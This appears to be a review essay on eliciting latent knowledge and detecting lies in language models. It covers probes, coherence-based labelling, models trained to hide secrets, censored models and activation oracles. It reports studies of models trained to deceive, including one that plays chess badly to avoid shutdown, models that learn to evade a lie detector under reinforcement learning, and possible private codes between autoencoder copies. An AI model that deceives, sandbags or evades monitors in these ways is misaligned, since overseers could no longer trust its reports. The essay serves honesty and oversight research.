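If models reported honestly what they know, developers would not have to turn that knowledge into instructions or chess puzzles. They could train a model to answer truthfully on questions with known answers, then ask it about everything else. To test whether this honesty carries over, experimenters pick questions they can answer, keep the answers out of training and use them only to score the model's responses. They also need a baseline, usually the same model without the method, and ideally a ceiling, such as the same model trained on the true answers.

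A good score doesn't by itself show that a model is a direct translator, which reports what it knows, rather than a human simulator, which gives the answers people would give. Only questions that people get wrong can distinguish the two. Suppose people get 60 out of 100 questions right and the model knows the answers to 80. The simulator will score about 60 and the translator about 80. Experimenters can run this test only on questions whose answers somebody knows, so they have to assume that models behave the same way on questions whose answers nobody knows.

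In most of the tests, the hidden knowledge is also something that fits in a short sentence, such as a secret word or a censored event. An intuition may combine thousands of weak cues, so a method that finds a secret word could still fail to elicit an intuition.

### Early searches for truth inside models

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones without using any labels. They completed each question twice, once with "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The probe minimises

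[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is smallest when one of them is zero, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), CCS did better on ten language datasets than asking the model directly.

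But properties other than truth can also satisfy the formula. In 2023, several of the researchers who later developed MONA added a character's opinion to each prompt and found that CCS could pick out whether a statement agreed with the character instead of whether it was correct. Exactly one of the two versions of each statement agrees with the character, so a probe that tracks agreement can be as consistent and confident as one that tracks truth. Such a probe is a small-scale human simulator, since it tracks what a character thinks.

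Probes trained on labelled statements also have difficulty with unfamiliar material. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that these probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to other formats.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, which OpenAI researchers studied in 2023, a weaker model stands in for the human assessor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an extra reward for confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It avoided some of its supervisor's mistakes but fell well short of what it could do. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* adds that these methods often failed to give a useful signal for reward models, which score answers during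 training. The result is only weak evidence against models learning the instrumental policy, because a small model's mistakes may be harder to imitate than a person's.

In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues came closer to the vault problem with "quirky" models, which they trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes to look for the correct answer inside each model. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any the probe was trained on. This favours the direct translator, since the models still held the correct answer internally when they gave a false one. However, they had learned to give the false answers in a brief round of extra training, which may have left most of their knowledge intact.

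### Labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also did without labels, but required much more than CCS does. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a complete set of labels from which the model could predict each label by looking at the others. It maximises

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

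where yᵢ is the label for example xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

Wen and colleagues give an example in which the model labels four claims as true or false. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the reverse. The other two are that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse. Ruling out contradictions leaves four ways to label the claims. The best one labels the claims favoring honesty and correct code as true, because a model that sees one of those labels will predict the other.

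The team then trained Llama models on the labels this search produced and compared them with models trained on external labels. The table gives their accuracy on new examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | CCS | Consistent labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (true) |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (true) |
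| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (true) |

Without any training or examples, the same models often did no better than guessing on the first three tasks. The accuracy of the labels doesn't fully explain the improvement, because equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors helped much less.

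Of these experiments, the blog task comes closest to testing an intuition. Nothing in a post settles whether a man wrote it, so a reader has to weigh many small clues of style and subject. Five people the team recruited got only 60% right. A model that simulated them would have scored about the same, so the score of 79.7% favours the direct translator. The results on misconceptions also favour it, but less strongly, because a model could get those questions right by simulating a well-informed person. Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama had already seen the test material, but they argue that prior exposure is unlikely to explain their results.

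They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with no human labels. When another model rated the assistant, its average score matched that of an assistant trained on the company's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

The method can only find a concept that already stands out to the model. To show this, the team invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its labels were no better than chance, since nothing in the question suggested that the sun mattered. An intuition with no name in human language would likewise be hard to elicit, because the person asking could not say what the labels should be about.

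### When the most consistent answer is not the true one

Canavan and colleagues tested methods that use no labels, as well as methods that learn from easy questions and then answer hard ones. Instead of Wen and colleagues' search, they used a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They built datasets with three complications that real problems are likely to have.

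The first was a distracting feature, a mention in the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a maths problem. It lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the methods had to judge whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Almost all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. So did a probe trained only on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger.

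Among the methods that use no human judgements, these results favour the human simulator most clearly. Nobody rewarded the models for agreeing with anyone. The beliefs of a person in the prompt were easier for the methods to find than the truth.

The second complication was an unbalanced set of examples. A developer looking for sabotage will mostly have examples of harmless code. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe sequences of computer commands, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75 at telling malicious sequences from safe ones. (The score is AUROC, as for the retinal photographs, and guessing gives 0.5.) The probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a large Llama model and 0.67 on a small one. A notion of truth learned from trivial questions can therefore work surprisingly well on a very different task, although the same probe had failed on political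 statements.

For the third complication, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, when they should have been much less so. This included methods that scored above 0.8 on the maths. Combining several probes, or combining labelled easy questions with consistency, only partly helped. The team warns that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the answers to check against.

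Consistency can also recover opinions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a model used consistent labels to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when it used the real answers as examples. A set of labels can therefore be perfectly coherent because it describes somebody's point of view. Which view the method finds depends on the prompt and on what the model had already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and proves that this kind of self-improvement works when the prior approximates the process that generated the data well. It is hard to know whether that condition holds for questions nobody can check.

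Consistency is also harder to check on longer problems. UK AISI notes that existing tests use questions with obvious counterparts, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". In general, a model would have to discover which other questions bear on its answer, and nobody knows whether consistency within groups of a fixed size is enough to make all the answers consistent. Irving met the same difficulty when trying to judge background material from small groups of statements.

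### Facts that models were trained to conceal

Other experiments start with a model that has learned to deny something it knows. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of such models. The first gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The second followed an instruction written in a simple code without revealing the instruction. The third answered as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. No training example stated the secret word or the gender, so the models had to infer them.

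A smaller model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret. As a baseline, it saw only a question and the model's reply, and it learned nothing from a refusal. The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. With this or a similar technique, the auditor correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. It largely failed with the secret word, but did better when the model had to give the word in another language.

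Tools that read the model's internal activity also beat the baseline on the instruction and the gender, though by less. When the model refuses a direct question, it may not need to recall the secret at all, which would leave nothing for the tools to read. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with a secret word, found such tools effective. In a draft of the later work, training without unrelated conversations biased the model's activity towards the secret and made the tools look unrealistically good. The team expects secrets that arise in ordinary training to be more spread out and harder to extract.

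In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for concealment in existing models instead of creating it for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models occasionally answer correctly, so they must know at least some of the facts. The team wrote 90 questions and collected from an uncensored model more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention.

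Over ten attempts at each question, one Qwen model with 8 billion parameters revealed 26% of the facts about censored subjects. After training to be honest about unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. Honesty may have extended to the censored subjects, but training on ordinary chat data also made the model more truthful, though by less. Both kinds of training may have worked partly by damaging the censorship. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations had a similar effect.

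Another successful technique was to show the model a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official line and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply, and have the model write the reply. This also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. But writing that reply means predicting how a certain kind of speaker would answer, which is what a simulator does. The prediction was accurate because many people have written truthfully about these events. The experiment therefore favours neither the translator nor the simulator, and gives no reason to think either would reveal something no person has written down.

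### Training for honesty and detecting lies

Honesty training changes what a model says, while lie detection estimates whether the model believes what it said. In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of the two on deliberately dishonest models, 32 of them according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. A summary titled *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that generic honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model to classify its own statements detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

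Some of the improvement may have little to do with honesty. In a discussion beneath *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, researchers agreed that training for concealment is often so fragile that almost any further training breaks it. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* tested the idea more directly. On the task of guessing an author's gender, it compared training on true final answers with training on false ones, some of which contradicted the reasoning before them. Both kinds of training changed the model's behaviour in the same way on the 90 censorship questions. If models had a general tendency to be honest, the two should have pushed it in opposite directions.

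This negative result matters for the plan to train a reporter on checkable questions, because giving true answers to one kind of question did not seem to teach the model a general rule to tell the truth. But the result doesn't show that the model learned to please an assessor instead.

A lie detector can also be used in training, but the model may then learn to evade it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that in reinforcement learning with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, the model's rate of deception peaked at 95% when nothing kept it close to its original behaviour. With a strong penalty for drifting from that behaviour, the rate fell to as little as 25%. *Avoiding AI Deception*, an account of the same work, reports that the weakly restrained models answered almost entirely with lies the detector missed. These models followed the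 instrumental policy, with a detector instead of a person as the assessor. The penalty helped because the original model was honest, but developers could not assume this of a model whose honesty they were trying to establish.

Testing a lie detector requires a model that believes one thing and says another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) argues that many models used in earlier tests may not meet this requirement. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex. The paper surveys seven families of such models and finds little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One existing model that was meant to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

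The team therefore trained 13 new models and looked for the hidden belief in the reasoning each one wrote before answering. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. For instance, a model that believed its user was a woman translated "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form *allée*, but denied knowing the user's gender. The newer versions of this model used the hidden belief in 78% of unfamiliar cases where it was relevant.

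The table compares three detectors on models prompted to lie and on the 13 models trained to lie. The figures are medians of balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
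| Internal activity when answering "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the team had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them. Among 31 models instructed to lie, detection worked better on the more capable ones. We don't know whether the same is true of trained liars. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might help an auditor who has other evidence, but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

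Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested generalisation most directly, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They got open models to lie in 12 settings, such as playing chess badly to avoid being shut down or denying facts while acting as a company's spokesman. They then trained models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied, using half the kinds of lie, and tested them on the other half. On familiar kinds, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new ones it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Training on more varied lies didn't help. The detection skill transferred only between lies that were similar on the surface, such as two kinds of feigned inability.

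A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with no training. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. Casademunt and colleagues saw the same pattern, and their smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A third-person question works well if the model can tell from the transcript that a statement is false. It is less useful for finding out why the model gave an answer. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, models chose an answer because it had a star beside it, then justified the choice by the answer's content. The researchers suggest that the part of the model writing the explanation may not have had access to the star's influence. If so, the model was neither reporting what it knew nor pleasing an assessor, and training it to confess could not have taught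 it that the star had affected its choice.

### Turning internal states into text

The newest tools are meant to avoid relying on the model's own answers. An activation oracle, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as part of its input and answers questions about it in ordinary language. Researchers train it on tasks that include answering questions with known answers and predicting the text around the point where they recorded the activity. They hope it will then also report things that appear nowhere in the text, such as knowledge the other model acquired in later training.

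This resembles the reporter in the vault and has the same weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the internal activity and infer its answer from that text, much as a human simulator works from the camera footage. To rule this out, a test has to use facts that nobody could infer from the text.

An oracle's individual answers are also hard to assess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that they don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention something is no more informative. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the internal activity contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

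Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives a piece of internal activity h, a long list of numbers, and writes a short description z. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as the average of

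1 − cos(AR(z), h),

where AR(z) is the rebuilt list. The result is zero when the rebuilt list points in exactly the same direction as the original. No person judges the descriptions, so there is no assessor for the model to please.

But a description can be useful for rebuilding the numbers without being true. The formula doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, like the dishonest reporters in ARC's contest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that an initial round of training on summaries Claude wrote of the preceding text ties the descriptions to English at the start. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain demonstrably false claims about the input, and further training doesn't make these less frequent.

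In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint has misled a model, and expose a fabrication the model didn't mention. The descriptions got better at all of these early in training, but later got worse at some. Reading activity from several layers and positions in the text improved the results, and other changes reduced false claims. The later decline suggests that rebuilding the numbers and informing an auditor are different goals, even if they coincide at first.

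UK AISI's agenda on *Interpretability* asks whether such methods find what a model believes or what it believes a user believes. The blog task could help answer this. Experimenters would train an oracle or a reporter only on posts whose authors people identify correctly, then score it on the posts that people get wrong. A human simulator would repeat nearly all of their mistakes, while a direct translator would correct as many as the model's knowledge allowed. The model's knowledge in this task would also be spread over many weak cues, unlike its knowledge of a secret word.
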